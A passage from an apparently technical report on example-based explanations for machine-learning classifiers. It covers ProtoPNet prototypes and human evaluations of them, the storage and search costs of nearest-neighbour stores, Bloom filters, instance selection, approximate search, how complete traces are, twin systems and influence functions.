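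ProtoPNet averaged 78.6% accuracy across six encoders, compared with 79.4% for ordinary networks built on the same encoders. Depending on the encoder, the difference ranged from a gain of 2.9 percentage points for ProtoPNet to a loss of 3.5. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but each prediction then drew on 6,000 prototypes.

ProtoPNet's explanations are more specific than those of L-means. Two woodpeckers of the same species share ten prototypes, but the matching regions and scores differ between photographs. A user can check each match by eye, provided that the network's similarity scores reflect what looks alike to the user.

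### Do the matching parts look alike to people?

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if the patches it scores as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa. They tested both directions on the bird photographs.

In the first experiment, they changed the pixels in parts of a photograph, by amounts too small for a person to see, to make a prototype match the wrong place. For instance, a prototype of a bird's head would match the bird's stomach better than its head. They tried this with the five strongest prototypes for each of 200 correctly classified photographs, and counted a success if at least one of the five matches moved. The attack succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one encoder and 93.0% with another. In the examples they show, the model still predicted the correct species, but its explanation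 became absurd.

In the second experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files. Such a difference might arise if the photographs came from different sources, and people can barely see it. When the network was tested on uncompressed photographs of those species, the similarity scores fell sharply and overall accuracy dropped from about 81% to between 45% and 50%. The photographs of the other 100 species were the same in both tests, so accuracy on the affected species must have fallen by roughly 60 to 70 points. The network had learned to recognise compression, which a user could not have discovered from its pictures of heads and wings.

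These experiments show that the explanation can fail, but not how often it fails on ordinary photographs, and the researchers judged the similarity themselves. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, evaluate six models of this kind on images of birds, cars, and a mix of cats, dogs and other animals. In one task, workers judged whether a prototype marked a relevant part of the subject. In another, they saw two pairs of images, each showing a prototype and the region it matched in a new photograph, and chose the pair that was more alike or answered "Both" or "None".

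| Model | Prototype acceptable on its own | Prototype and matched region alike |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |

The second column of figures is low for every model, even those whose prototypes people liked. The wording of the task may have lowered it, because a worker who saw a similarity in both pairs might still have chosen only the better one. But the wording can't be the whole explanation. If workers had always chosen exactly one pair, the average would have been 50%. The actual average was about 36% across all the methods tested, including a baseline, so workers must have answered "None" at least 28% of the time. The task also used the most important prototypes for each prediction, rather than weaker matches.

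In a third task, workers saw the ten strongest prototypes for a photograph, with a class number and a confidence level for each, and guessed the model's prediction. For ProtoPNet, they were right 96% of the time. But they could do this by comparing the numbers without looking at the birds, so the result shows that the final sum is easy to follow but doesn't show that the matches make sense. For ProtoPool, whose prototypes each belong to several classes, they were right only 49% of the time.

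*HIVE* (2021), an earlier study with nearly 1,000 participants, tested four explanation methods, including ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. It found that explanations led people to trust even incorrect predictions. Davoodi and colleagues object that *HIVE* asked participants for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, and that it showed prototypes as rectangles, which can cover much more of the image than the network responded to. Their own study used simpler choices and more exact outlines, and still found poor agreement between people and networks.

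### Attempts to close the gap

Hoffmann and colleagues tried two remedies. Training on deliberately altered photographs cut the success rate of the first attack to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell by about 20 points, to 56.3% and 58.8%. Compressing random training photographs of all species worked better against the JPEG problem. It raised accuracy on uncompressed photographs to between 76% and 78% and made the similarity scores much steadier, though not completely steady. This second remedy takes little extra work, but a builder has to know about the problem before applying it.

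Another approach is to tell the user what kind of similarity the network found. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds scores for how much features such as hue, shape and texture contributed to a match. Four prototypes of the white pelican look nearly the same, but by these scores one depends mainly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

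*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on part-prototype models and lists many other proposals. Some models show several patches for each prototype, so the user can see what the patches have in common. Others separate colour from shape and texture, or penalise a prototype if its score depends on parts of the image outside the highlighted region. The review nevertheless concludes that these models are not yet a competitive alternative to post hoc explanations. Training the same model again can produce different prototypes, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of the explanations.

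The review also describes a case in which prototypes worked as intended. A model for classifying skin lesions had learned a prototype of coloured patches that appeared only in the photographs of benign lesions. Anyone looking at that prototype could see that the model was relying on something other than the skin. A picture can reveal this kind of shortcut because the patches are visible, but it could not have revealed the JPEG compression.

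*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) gives users a larger role. They flag a prototype whose patches seem to show two different things, sort the patches into two groups, and then judge whether the two new prototypes are more consistent than the old one. Users may be inclined to approve the new prototypes because they sorted the patches themselves. Elhadri and colleagues add that such feedback can reduce accuracy when the useful features are not the ones people expect.

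*DisParQ* (2026) uses a stricter test, with 120 participants. They see pictures of a prototype and a new image with four marked regions, and say which region the prototype corresponds to, or "None of the above". The correct answer is the region the model chose, so a participant who guesses among the five options will be right 20% of the time. This measures whether people can predict the model's match, which is harder than agreeing with a match they have already been shown.

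### Heart recordings

Prototype models for ECGs began with single heartbeats. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019) describes ProSeNet, which learned prototypes from a standard set of labelled beats. One prototype shows the long flat line of a dropped beat, and another shows a premature contraction followed by a long pause. Two independent cardiologists confirmed that the model had learned meaningful patterns. Their judgment supports the prototypes, but the bird studies show that people can approve of a prototype and still reject the matches a network makes with it.

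A full ECG is harder to classify because one patient can have several conditions at once. ProtoPNet's training pushes each image away from the prototypes of every class except its own. If applied to one label at a time, this training would push a recording that shows two conditions away from prototypes that fit it. ProtoECGNet, which Sahil Sethi, David Chen and colleagues presented in August 2025, is a case-based model for recordings with multiple labels. It uses contrastive learning, which draws some embeddings together and pushes others apart. *ProtoSSL* (2026) cites ProtoECGNet and studies how to train encoders without labels before adding prototypes that the program replaces with real training data.

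With a replacement step like ProtoPNet's, a cardiologist can compare a new recording with a real segment of an earlier patient's recording. The explanation still doesn't identify the other patients who shaped the prototype and its weight, just as it didn't identify the other birds. Mistaken matches are also harder to notice than in bird photos, where almost anyone can see that a stomach is not a head. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that flaws are less obvious in medical images, where differences between devices could mislead a network much as JPEG compression did.

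## How much memory and search time does the store need?

A prototype model stores and compares only a small set of points, but a classifier that keeps all its training examples must hold them in memory and search them for every prediction. An ordinary computer can do this exactly for about a million records. Larger stores usually need a shortcut, and most shortcuts affect which records a trace can include.

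### Exact search

The embeddings take up n × d × b bytes, where n is the number of records, d is the length of each embedding and b is the size of each number in bytes. The e-SNLI training set has about 550,000 sentence pairs. If each pair's embedding has 1,024 four-byte numbers, the embeddings take up 550,000 × 1,024 × 4 bytes, or about 2.25 GB.

The program can take the vote using only the stored embeddings and labels, but it also has to keep the original records to explain the prediction, because people can't read embeddings. A pair of short sentences takes perhaps 150 bytes, so the e-SNLI texts add less than 0.1 GB. The same number of photographs, at 100 kilobytes each, would add 55 GB.

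An exact search compares the new embedding with every stored one, which takes about n × d multiplications, or 563 million for e-SNLI. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) did this in one matrix multiplication for the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Reading the embeddings from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. At 50 GB per second, reading the 2.25 GB of e-SNLI embeddings takes 45 milliseconds. A billion embeddings of the same length would fill 4.1 terabytes and take 82 seconds to read.

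A better encoder can work with fewer records. In tests by Geirhos and colleagues, an encoder with 21 million parameters needed all 1.28 million photographs to reach the accuracy that one with 300 million parameters reached with about 70,000. With its embeddings, the larger encoder takes up about 1.5 GB, compared with about 2.1 GB for the smaller one, but its predictions can be traced to only about 70,000 photographs.

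### Lookup tables

With N memories and M-bit addresses, WiSARD needs N × 2ᴹ bits per class. A single table for a 784-bit digit image would have 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, about 1.7 × 10¹⁵⁶ times the number of atoms in the visible universe, by Susskind and colleagues' estimate. Splitting the image among 28 memories with 28-bit addresses reduces this to 28 × 2²⁸ bits, or 0.94 GB per class. Ten digits take 9.4 GB, and *Weightless Neural Networks as Memory Segmented Bloom Filters* (Santiago, Verona and colleagues, 2020) reports the same figure for this design.

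Almost all of that space is empty. Each digit has about 6,000 training images, and each image writes to one cell per memory, so at most about 0.002% of the 268 million cells in a memory can hold a 1. A dictionary, which stores only the addresses in use, takes 1.4 MB and makes the same predictions if the bits are grouped the same way.

Record lists would take 6.7 MB if each of the 60,000 training images added a four-byte identifier to one list in each of 28 memories. Alternatively, a program could keep the images themselves, which take 5.9 MB at one bit per pixel, and find the matching records when someone asks for a trace. Either way, the dictionary and the trace data together need less than 0.1% of the space of the plain tables.

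### Bloom filters and hits that no record wrote

A Bloom filter saves more memory by not storing the addresses themselves. It is a row of m bits, all 0 at first, with k hash functions that each turn an address into a position in the row. To add an address, the program sets its k positions to 1. To check an address, the program counts a hit if all k of its positions are 1.

Suppose a filter has eight bits and two hash functions. The address from record x1 sets bits 1 and 4, and the address from record x2 sets bits 2 and 6. A new case has an address that no training record used, which hashes to bits 4 and 6. Both bits are already 1, so the filter reports a hit, which is a false positive. Each record set one of the two bits, but neither had this address, so the hit cannot be traced to either one. The filter never misses a stored address, because storing an address sets all its bits to 1.

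To hold n addresses with a false-positive rate of p, a filter needs

m = −n ln(p) / (ln 2)² bits and k = (m/n) ln 2 hash functions.

Santiago and colleagues sized each filter for 5,000 addresses and a false-positive rate of 10%, which requires 23,963 bits and four hash functions, after rounding up. The 280 filters for the ten digits take 819 KB. Accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 91.7% for the plain tables. If each filter held 5,000 addresses, a class with no genuine matches would still get an average of 2.8 false hits from its 28 filters. These hits count towards the prediction, so a complete trace would have to mark them as collisions.

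Santiago and colleagues argue that false positives can help the classifier generalise. When they raised the false-positive rate to 50%, the filters shrank by a factor of about 3.3, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.3% or 1.77% (the paper gives both figures). At that rate, a class could get 14 of its 28 hits by collision.

The paper reports a maximum saving over plain tables of six orders of magnitude, but its measurements give a factor of about 112,000, or five orders of magnitude. Most of the saving comes from leaving out empty cells, which a dictionary does without any false positives. For the digits, the Bloom filters were only 40% smaller than the dictionary. That seems too small a saving to justify false positives in a classifier that has to explain its predictions, unless it must run on a very small device.

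Later designs for such devices are even smaller. Susskind and colleagues' models, which use counters during training, were on average 51% smaller than those of Santiago and colleagues and made 41% fewer errors. *ULEEN* reached 98.46% accuracy on the digits by filling its Bloom filters through gradient training, so even a true hit can no longer be traced to particular training records.

### Keeping fewer records

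Instance selection reduces the number of records in the store. *Meta-Instance Selection. Instance Selection as a Classification Problem with Meta-Features* (2025) dates the first methods to the late 1960s and early 1970s, and names two later ones, Drop3 and ICF, as the most widely used. *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025) describes one of the oldest methods, the condensed nearest neighbour rule. It starts with one random record and classifies each of the others by its nearest neighbour among the records kept so far. It keeps every record it misclassifies, and repeats the process until a full pass adds no records.

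The records that condensing keeps can depend on which one the program starts with. The lender's store has two approvals, A (2, 3) and D (3, 7), and three refusals, B (3, 5), C (6, 3) and E (8, 3). If the program starts with C and takes the others in order, it keeps A, B, C and D. If it starts with E, it keeps A, B, D and E. For an applicant at (3, 3), the three nearest records in the first store are A, B and C, so the majority vote is to refuse the loan. In the second store they are A, B and D, so the vote is to approve it. Condensing guarantees correct answers only for the training examples and only with k = 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover a vote of three.

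The edited nearest neighbour rule is instead meant to remove records that look like mistakes. It drops each record whose label differs from the majority label of its nearest neighbours. With three neighbours, it would remove A, B and D from the lender's store and leave only refusals, so every future applicant would be refused. Five records are far too few for this method, but it can also remove rare, genuine cases from a large store.

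After either procedure, the trace is still exact for the smaller store, but it can no longer include a dropped record, even if that record is the closest match to a new case. An applicant who knows of a similar loan that the lender approved might not find it in any trace.

Shafaei, Shahabi Sani and Lan (2026), in *Randomized Weighted Distance Nearest Neighbor Classification*, compared several ways of keeping about 1% of the training records. They used half of each dataset for training and classified by the single nearest record:

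| Records kept | Error, SmartGrid | Error, Malware | Time to shrink the store, SmartGrid | Search time, SmartGrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.8% | 6.3% | None | 5.48 s |
| Random 1% | 14.0% | 34.0% | None | 0.14 s |
| Weighted, chosen at random | 11.0% | 22.0% | 7.83 s | 0.91 s |
| Weighted, chosen by full search | 5.7% | Did not finish | 887.85 s | 0.92 s |
| Synthetic | 2.8% | 28.2% | 51.95 s | 0.15 s |

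Two of the small stores were more accurate than the full one on SmartGrid, but on Malware even the best small store made more than three times as many errors as the full one. Synthetic records did best on SmartGrid. Like learned prototypes, though, they match no real case, and Shafaei and colleagues warn that this lack of interpretability may limit their use.

The weighted methods give each kept record a radius, which is its distance to the nearest record with a different label. They drop the other records within that radius and divide distances by the radius when they classify. Suppose record P is at distance 4 from a new case and has a radius of 5, while record Q is at distance 2 and has a radius of 1. P's weighted distance is 0.8 and Q's is 2, so the new case gets P's label although Q is closer. A trace therefore has to include the radius, which may depend on a record the program has dropped.

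### Approximate search

Another option is to keep every record but compare the query with only some of them. An approximate search uses an index to pick out promising candidates. Its usual measure of quality is recall, the share of the true k nearest neighbours that it returns. If it finds nine of the true ten, recall is 90%.

Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *NeuRoute*, built an index that works much like a lookup table with a list of records in each cell. A small neural network turns each embedding into a 22-bit address, which gives about 4.2 million cells for a billion records, or 238 records per cell on average. For a query, the program reads the cell at its address and others whose addresses differ in the least certain bits. It then narrows down the candidates and computes exact distances for those that remain. These are their results for a billion image descriptors on one machine:

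| Index | Recall for ten neighbours | Queries per second | Storage | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRoute | 90.3% | 2,414 | 127 GB | 0.8 hours |
| DiskANN | 90.4% | 2,744 | 341 GB | 18 hours |
| IVF-PQ, a fast setting | 28.2% | 43,534 | 40 GB | 32 hours |

IVF-PQ saves space by replacing each embedding with a short code, but its recall never exceeded 63.9%, so it missed more than a third of the true neighbours. The descriptors were also only 128 bytes each, while an embedding of 1,024 four-byte numbers is 32 times as large. In a separate test with about ten million embeddings of 1,536 numbers, Wang and colleagues' index took 54 GB and 45 minutes to build.

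An index on disk needs less working memory. *Scalable Disk-Based Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search with Page-Aligned Graph* (2025) and *LAANN* (2026) both describe searching a billion records with memory equal to about 30% of the dataset's size. For the 128 GB of descriptors, that would be about 38 GB.

Missing some of the true nearest neighbours may hardly affect the vote. Dimitropoulos (2026), in *ANN Search*, took the 100 nearest neighbours of each test image in four datasets and replaced 60 of them with the next-nearest images. The share of neighbours with the correct label stayed between 94% and 98% of its original value.

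The test was favourable because it always replaced neighbours with the next nearest records, whereas a real index can return records that are further away. The result is also an average, and when a vote is close, a few different neighbours can reverse the decision, as they did for the loan applicant.

The trace of an approximate search correctly lists the records that voted, but those records may not be the most similar cases in the store. If someone disputes a decision, a program can run an exact search afterwards, which takes a fraction of a second for 550,000 records and is practical for a single complaint even with a billion. If the true nearest neighbours support a different answer, a search error caused the decision.

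### Voting on a random sample

When the full store does not fit in memory, the NN-kNN classifier in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* compares each new case with a sample of stored cases drawn evenly from all classes. On CIFAR-10, a sample of 500 images is 1% of the 50,000 training images, so the training image most similar to a new one has a 1% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains any of the 20 most similar images is 18%. With a sample of 2,000, these chances rise to 4% and 56%.

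If the program draws a new sample for each query, two samples of 500 have only five images in common on average. If a user submits the same photograph twice and sees the top five records each time, the two lists will have nothing in common at least 95% of the time, because each record in the first list has a 1% chance of being in the second sample. Both lists can be exact traces of their own predictions, but a user would have good reason to doubt them.

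A builder could use one fixed sample for all queries, but then the program could never cite 99% of the records. The builder could instead save the random seed, the number from which the program generates the sample, with each prediction. The program could then reproduce the original trace, although a new query for the same photograph might still get a different trace. Deriving the seed from the photograph would give the same photograph the same trace every time, but changing a single pixel would produce a new sample.

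### Adding and removing records

A plain kNN store can grow without retraining, because the program only has to add an embedding and a label for each new example. Geirhos and colleagues added 64 new classes to their ImageNet store in this way. The classifier correctly labelled about 87% of test images from the new classes, and its accuracy on the old ones changed by at most 0.04 percentage points. In a test with 10,000 species of plants and animals, five to ten photographs of a new species were enough to greatly improve how well it was recognised.

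Expanding the store quickly can lower the quality of its labels. When Geirhos and colleagues expanded theirs towards a billion images, accuracy kept improving, but another neural network had labelled the new images. *Memory-Modular Classification* (2025) describes a classifier that handles new classes by expanding or replacing its memory with images and texts from keyword searches on the web. In either system, tracing a prediction could lead to a record whose label no person had checked.

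Other kinds of store are harder to extend. NN-kNN learns a weight and a range for every record, and its developers leave adding records without retraining to future work. A Bloom filter has a fixed capacity. If a filter built for 5,000 addresses receives 10,000, its false-positive rate rises from about 10% to 43%. A program also can't safely delete an address from an ordinary Bloom filter, because other addresses may share its bits.

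Large stores also need a new index from time to time. *Scaling Laws for Grid-Based Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in High Dimensions* (2026) gives the total cost as

total cost = f₁ × (cost of building the index) + f₂ × (cost of a query) + cost of storage,

where f₁ and f₂ are how often each happens. The paper's grid index answers queries about 120 times more slowly than a competing one but takes much less time to build. It is cheaper overall only if the store needs a new index at least once every 2,600 to 20,400 queries, depending on the competitor. A store that changes constantly may therefore need a different index from one that rarely changes.

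Lack of space is seldom a good reason to delete old records. A lender that adds 1,000 applications a day, each with a 4,096-byte embedding, needs only 1.5 GB more storage each year. An outdated label is a better reason. If the lender changes its lending rules, an old refusal may accurately record what happened but be a bad precedent. Age alone doesn't show that a label is outdated, since many old decisions would be the same under the new rules.

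Harmful records can also be found by counting how often each one contributes to a wrong answer. Geirhos and colleagues did this by classifying every ImageNet training image by its neighbours, leaving out the image itself. With their best voting rule, deleting the worst records raised accuracy from 83.6% to 83.7%, while reducing their weight raised it to 84.1%. Reducing their weight is also better for tracing predictions, because the records can still be cited.

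The encoder sometimes becomes outdated before the records do. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that large changes in the data may require a new one. The program must then recompute every embedding from the original records, which changes all the distances. To preserve the old explanations, it can log each trace when it makes the prediction. Five record numbers and their weights take about 40 bytes, so a million predictions need about 40 MB. The log is useful only if an archive keeps every record listed in it, including those the classifier no longer uses.

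## Does the list contain everything the prediction depended on?

A trace that lists every voter and its weight is enough to recompute a vote, but it can omit records that affected the outcome. Some stored records had no vote but would have had one if a voter had been missing. The encoder, which determines which records count as close, was also trained on examples that may not be in the list. A program may also show only some of the voters to keep the list short.

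### Showing fewer records than the classifier used

Su and colleagues distinguish three cases by comparing n, the number of records the classifier uses, with m, the number it shows:

| Case | Records used (n) | Records shown (m) | What it gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | All relevant ones | All of them | Simplicity | A random forest that lists all 566 examples behind a prediction |
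| II | All relevant ones | Some of them | Faithfulness | A kernel average that shows only the five closest records |
| III | Some of the relevant ones | The same ones | Accuracy | A plain vote of five records |

Case III may reduce accuracy very little. Boström's shortened forests predicted about as well as the full ones, and Su and colleagues saw similar results with anything from one to nine neighbours. Case II is riskier because the records shown may not support the prediction.

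Card and colleagues measured this risk. Their classifier gives every training record some weight, and they checked how often the k closest records alone produce the same label as the full vote:

| Dataset | Accuracy of the full vote | Agreement, k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.955 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Subjectivity | 0.946 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
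| Fashion-MNIST | 0.927 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| IMDB | 0.904 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.897 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.866 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Adult Income | 0.850 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Covertype | 0.760 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Amazon | 0.738 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Short lists work best on the five datasets where the classifier is most accurate. On CIFAR-10, the five closest records give the same label as the full vote 98% of the time. They do so 84% of the time on Stack Overflow, which sorts questions into 20 topics, and only 77% of the time on Covertype. Even the 100 closest Covertype records match the full vote only 83% of the time. This is probably because hard cases have neighbours with mixed labels, so more distant records decide the outcome. If so, short lists are least reliable for the predictions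 that people have most reason to question.

High agreement also doesn't mean the other records were irrelevant. In the loan example, the Gaussian kernel with h = 2 gave approval 51.1% of the weight. The three closest records, A, B and C, hold 91% of the weight, but on their own they would produce a refusal, by 46.7% to 44.3%. Adding D restores the approval and makes it certain, because E's 2.2% is too small to reverse it. Card and colleagues report that for most of their test cases, the label becomes certain only after a substantial proportion of the nearest records has been counted. The records outside the list usually don't change the label, but they could have if their own labels had been different.

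A program that shortens the list has already computed the prediction from the full list, so it can easily check whether the displayed records alone give the same label and warn the user if they don't.

### Showing only the records that agree

Su and colleagues suggest a different remedy, which is to show the m nearest records whose majority label matches the prediction if the m nearest overall would contradict it.

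With k = 5, the lender's plain vote refuses the loan by three to two. The two nearest records are A, an approval, and B, a refusal, so showing both would not explain the refusal. The rule would show B and C, both refusals. The applicant would see a clear case for refusal and would not learn that the vote was close or that the lender approved A, the most similar applicant.

When five records vote between two classes, at least three have the winning label. A program can therefore fill a list of up to three with records that agree, whether the vote was five to zero or three to two. The user can't tell from such a list how strong the support was, and a wrong prediction can look as well supported as a right one.

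Su and colleagues also write that the records shown should be a representative sample of those the classifier used, to avoid misleading people. Choosing records because they agree with the prediction conflicts with that aim. If the list has to be short, giving the full tally beside it ("three refusals, two approvals") would remove most of the problem.

### The next records in line

Even a list of all the voters doesn't show what would have happened without one of them. With k = 3 and a plain vote, the lender refuses the loan because B and C outvote A. Suppose the lender removes B because its label was a mistake. D moves up from fourth place to third, and the vote becomes two to one for approval. The outcome without B depends on D's label, even though D was not in the original trace. If D were a refusal, the lender would still refuse the loan.

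B's weight of one-third therefore doesn't measure the effect of removing it. Removing B lowers the share for refusal from two-thirds to one-third because D is an approval. If D were a refusal, the share would not change.

A slightly longer list solves this problem. After any r records are removed, the k nearest remaining records all come from the original k + r nearest. If a program lists the five voters and the next five nearest records, a reader can work out the effect of removing any five records. This assumes that the distances stay the same, but they may change if the program rescales the features after an extreme value is removed.

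A kernel average needs no extra records, because its full trace already includes the whole store. Removing B deletes its weight and raises the share for approval from 51.1% to 73.4%.

In a large store, removing one voter will rarely change the predicted label, because the record that replaces it usually has the same label as the rest. But some votes are close, like the lender's, and a list of voters doesn't show whether the replacement would change the label.

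### Records that shaped the encoder

When a classifier uses a trained encoder, a training record can affect a prediction both by voting and by influencing how the encoder places other records, but the trace shows only the votes.

Suppose the lender's program learns from the five stored records how much each feature should count. Training on all five gives the two features equal weight, while training without E halves the weight of differences in the amount requested. With k = 3, these are the results:

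| Change | Trace | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | Refuse, 2–1 |
| Remove B from the store | A, C, D | Approve, 2–1 |
| Remove E from the store | A, B, C | Refuse, 2–1 |
| Remove E and train again | A, B, D | Approve, 2–1 |

E is the furthest record from the applicant and has no vote. Removing it from the store doesn't change the decision, but if it had never been in the training data, the lender would have approved the loan. The trace correctly shows which records produced this vote, given the encoder, but it leaves out the encoder's own dependence on the whole training set.

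Su and colleagues acknowledge this limit. When they tested the effect of removing records, they removed them only from the store and kept the encoder that had learned from them. Their tests therefore show how the vote would change without certain records, but not how the system would behave if those records had never existed. The difference is probably tiny for one record among 549,361, but it could be considerable for a large group, such as everything one careless annotator labelled.

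A builder can avoid the problem by using an encoder that was not trained on the stored records. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a test of a kNN vote that used a ready-made encoder. After 50 training examples were deleted, which required no retraining, the vote was 97.8% accurate. If the encoder was not trained on those examples either, the resulting classifier is identical to one built without them. But the encoder still learned how to measure similarity from other data, which can't be found by tracing a prediction to the stored records.

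Even with a frozen encoder, the list of examples can be incomplete if another part of the system learns from the stored records. *Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) presents MUNKEY, an image classifier built so that people can have their data deleted. Its frozen encoder finds the stored images nearest to a new one. Each stored image has its own token, a vector that training adjusts. For each neighbour, a second network makes a prediction from the new image and that neighbour's token, and the program averages these predictions. To delete an image, the program removes its entry.

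In one version, Laguna and colleagues trained the encoder on a separate fifth of the data, so no stored image influenced it. But they trained the second network on every stored image, and deleting an image from the store does not change that network. They therefore do not formally guarantee that a deleted image has lost all influence.

They tested for remaining influence with a membership inference attack, which tries to work out from a model's outputs whether an image was in its training data. The attack did little better than guessing when they tested the second network without the tokens. After 2% of a set of skin-lesion images were deleted, MUNKEY was 81.2% accurate on new images, compared with 81.8% for a version retrained without the deleted images. These results are encouraging, but an image could shift a network's decisions slightly without leaving anything an attack could detect.

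### Pairing a network with a case base

Su and colleagues point out that the trace of a kNN wrapper does not explain the original network. On ToxiGen, the DeBERTa model flagged 41 more test statements as toxic than its kNN wrapper did, so the two disagreed on at least 41 statements. If a website removed comments based on the network's predictions but showed the wrapper's neighbours as the reason, the neighbours would support the opposite decision wherever the two disagreed.

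Such a website would have built something close to a twin system. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, define a twin system as a neural network and a case-based system that run separately on the same dataset. The network makes the predictions, and the case-based system explains them with similar cases. They exclude systems in which the network only supplies features and the case base makes the prediction, so a wrapper is not a twin. Of the 90 papers they read in full, 34 described true twins, covering 21 different systems.

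A program connects the two parts by estimating how much each feature affects the network's predictions and using these estimates as weights when it searches for similar cases. One method, called sensitivity, sets a feature to zero, measures how far the network's prediction moves, and averages the result over the training set. Suppose a network predicts house prices, and setting the floor area to zero changes its predictions for the three houses in its training set by €40,000, €60,000 and €50,000. The sensitivity of floor area is then €50,000, so floor area counts for more in the search than a feature with a sensitivity of €5,000.

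These weights are averages, but a feature may matter a lot for some houses and hardly at all for others. Keane and Kenny describe South Korean experiments in which separate weights for each case worked much better than a single set for all cases. But the method used in those experiments could not explain an existing network, because it trained a network to produce weights instead of predictions. Nugent and Cunningham's system estimates the importance of features near the case being explained, which is closer to what a twin needs.

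The builder of a twin system can claim that the displayed cases resemble the new one in the features that matter to the network, provided the weights reflect those features accurately. Because the explanation is post hoc, it doesn't show that the network used those cases.

The cases may even contradict the prediction. Dodge (2022), in *Position*, describes an earlier study in which a program explained predictions of reoffending by counting the people in the training data with identical features. For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of these people had the predicted label. This could not have happened if the prediction had been a majority vote among the same people. Dodge therefore argues that similar cases are a sound explanation, meaning one that contains nothing untrue, only for kNN and similar classifiers. When the cases contradict the prediction, the user can at least tell that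 the prediction was not based on them. If the program selected only people with the predicted label, the user would never see such a contradiction.

### Estimating the influence of each training example

Influence functions address the question that a trace leaves open, which is how the trained model itself would differ without a certain example. The direct way to find out is to leave the example out, train the model again and compare the predictions. For the whole of e-SNLI, this would take 549,361 rounds of training. An influence function estimates the result from a single trained model:

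influence of z on z′ = g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is a training example and z′ is the new case. The gradient g(z) describes how the loss on z, a measure of the model's error, changes with each model parameter, and g(z′) does so for z′. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average training loss curves, which determines how far the parameters would move if z were missing. Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in the loss on z′.

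Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which it predicts for every case, and its loss is ½(θ − y)², where y is the correct value. Training on 100 examples with an average of 3 sets θ to 3, and H is 1. For a training example with y = 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3. For a new case with y = 4, it is −1. The influence is 3, so removing the example should raise the loss on the new case by about 3/100 = 0.03. The true rise, after recalculating the average without that example, is 0.031. The estimate is much worse when each example has more effect on θ. If the training values are 1, 2 and 6, the formula gives a rise of 1, but the true rise is about 2.6.

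*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that neural networks fit the assumptions of this formula poorly. The formula requires training to have reached a true minimum of the loss, but most networks stop before that, and the usual corrections change what the formula measures. Retraining the same network with different random choices can also noticeably change the apparent effect of leaving an example out, which is the quantity the formula is meant to estimate. Looking at one example at a time can also miss the effect of a group. If two examples are nearly identical, removing both may change the prediction a lot even if removing either one alone changes it little.

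Sindlinger and colleagues then tested what the supposedly influential examples contain. They used small language models, which predict the next piece of a text. They trained one on all the training sentences and another on only those without a certain grammatical pattern. For test sentences that only the first model handled correctly, they looked at the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores. For patterns like "there are few cars", up to 86% of these sentences had the pattern. For patterns like "the boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, while a simple search for matching words reached 100%. Facts were also difficult. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things that a fact connects, such as Paris but not France.

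A sentence without the pattern may still belong on the list, because "the boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But the researchers did not retrain the models without each listed sentence, so the results don't show which sentences are indirect evidence and which are errors. Such checks take a lot of computation. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes one that removed the 20, 50 or 100 examples ranked as most influential and trained from scratch, but it covered only four test passages. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting data in language models.

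An example can also influence a prediction without stating the answer. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared a word search with TrackStar, their gradient-based method, on a model with eight billion parameters. The word search was better at finding passages that state a fact, while TrackStar more often found passages that made the model more likely to give the right answer after one further training step on them. This test measures the effect of training on a passage again at the end, which may differ from the effect of never having trained on it.

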